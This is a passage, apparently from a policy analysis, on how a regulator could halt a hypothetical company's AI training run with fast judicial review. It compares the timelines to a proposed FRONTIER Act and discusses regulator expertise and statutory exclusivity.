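This procedure involves a judge, as in Anthropic's draft, and the halt takes effect immediately, as under the FRONTIER Act. Northmoor would get a judge's decision within a week, compared with a possible 45 days under the FRONTIER Act. If the regulator was wrong, the company would have paid $35 million for idle computers. A court might find a week too short to understand the evidence, so the judge should be able to extend the halt briefly while deciding.

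The regulator would need staff who could judge a technical finding in two days, and few governments have many such people. It could rely on the evaluator's tests for most facts and focus on whether the company's dates were realistic. Two days would probably be too short for a problem that no evaluator had examined.

If Congress also passed the FRONTIER Act, its exclusivity rule could hinder the regulator. The regulator would be acting on an unmet obligation, but Northmoor could argue that the regulator's real concern was an imminent catastrophe and that only the Secretary of Commerce could stop the run. The bill allows an exception if another law expressly refers to its section on emergency orders, so a federal halt law should include that reference.
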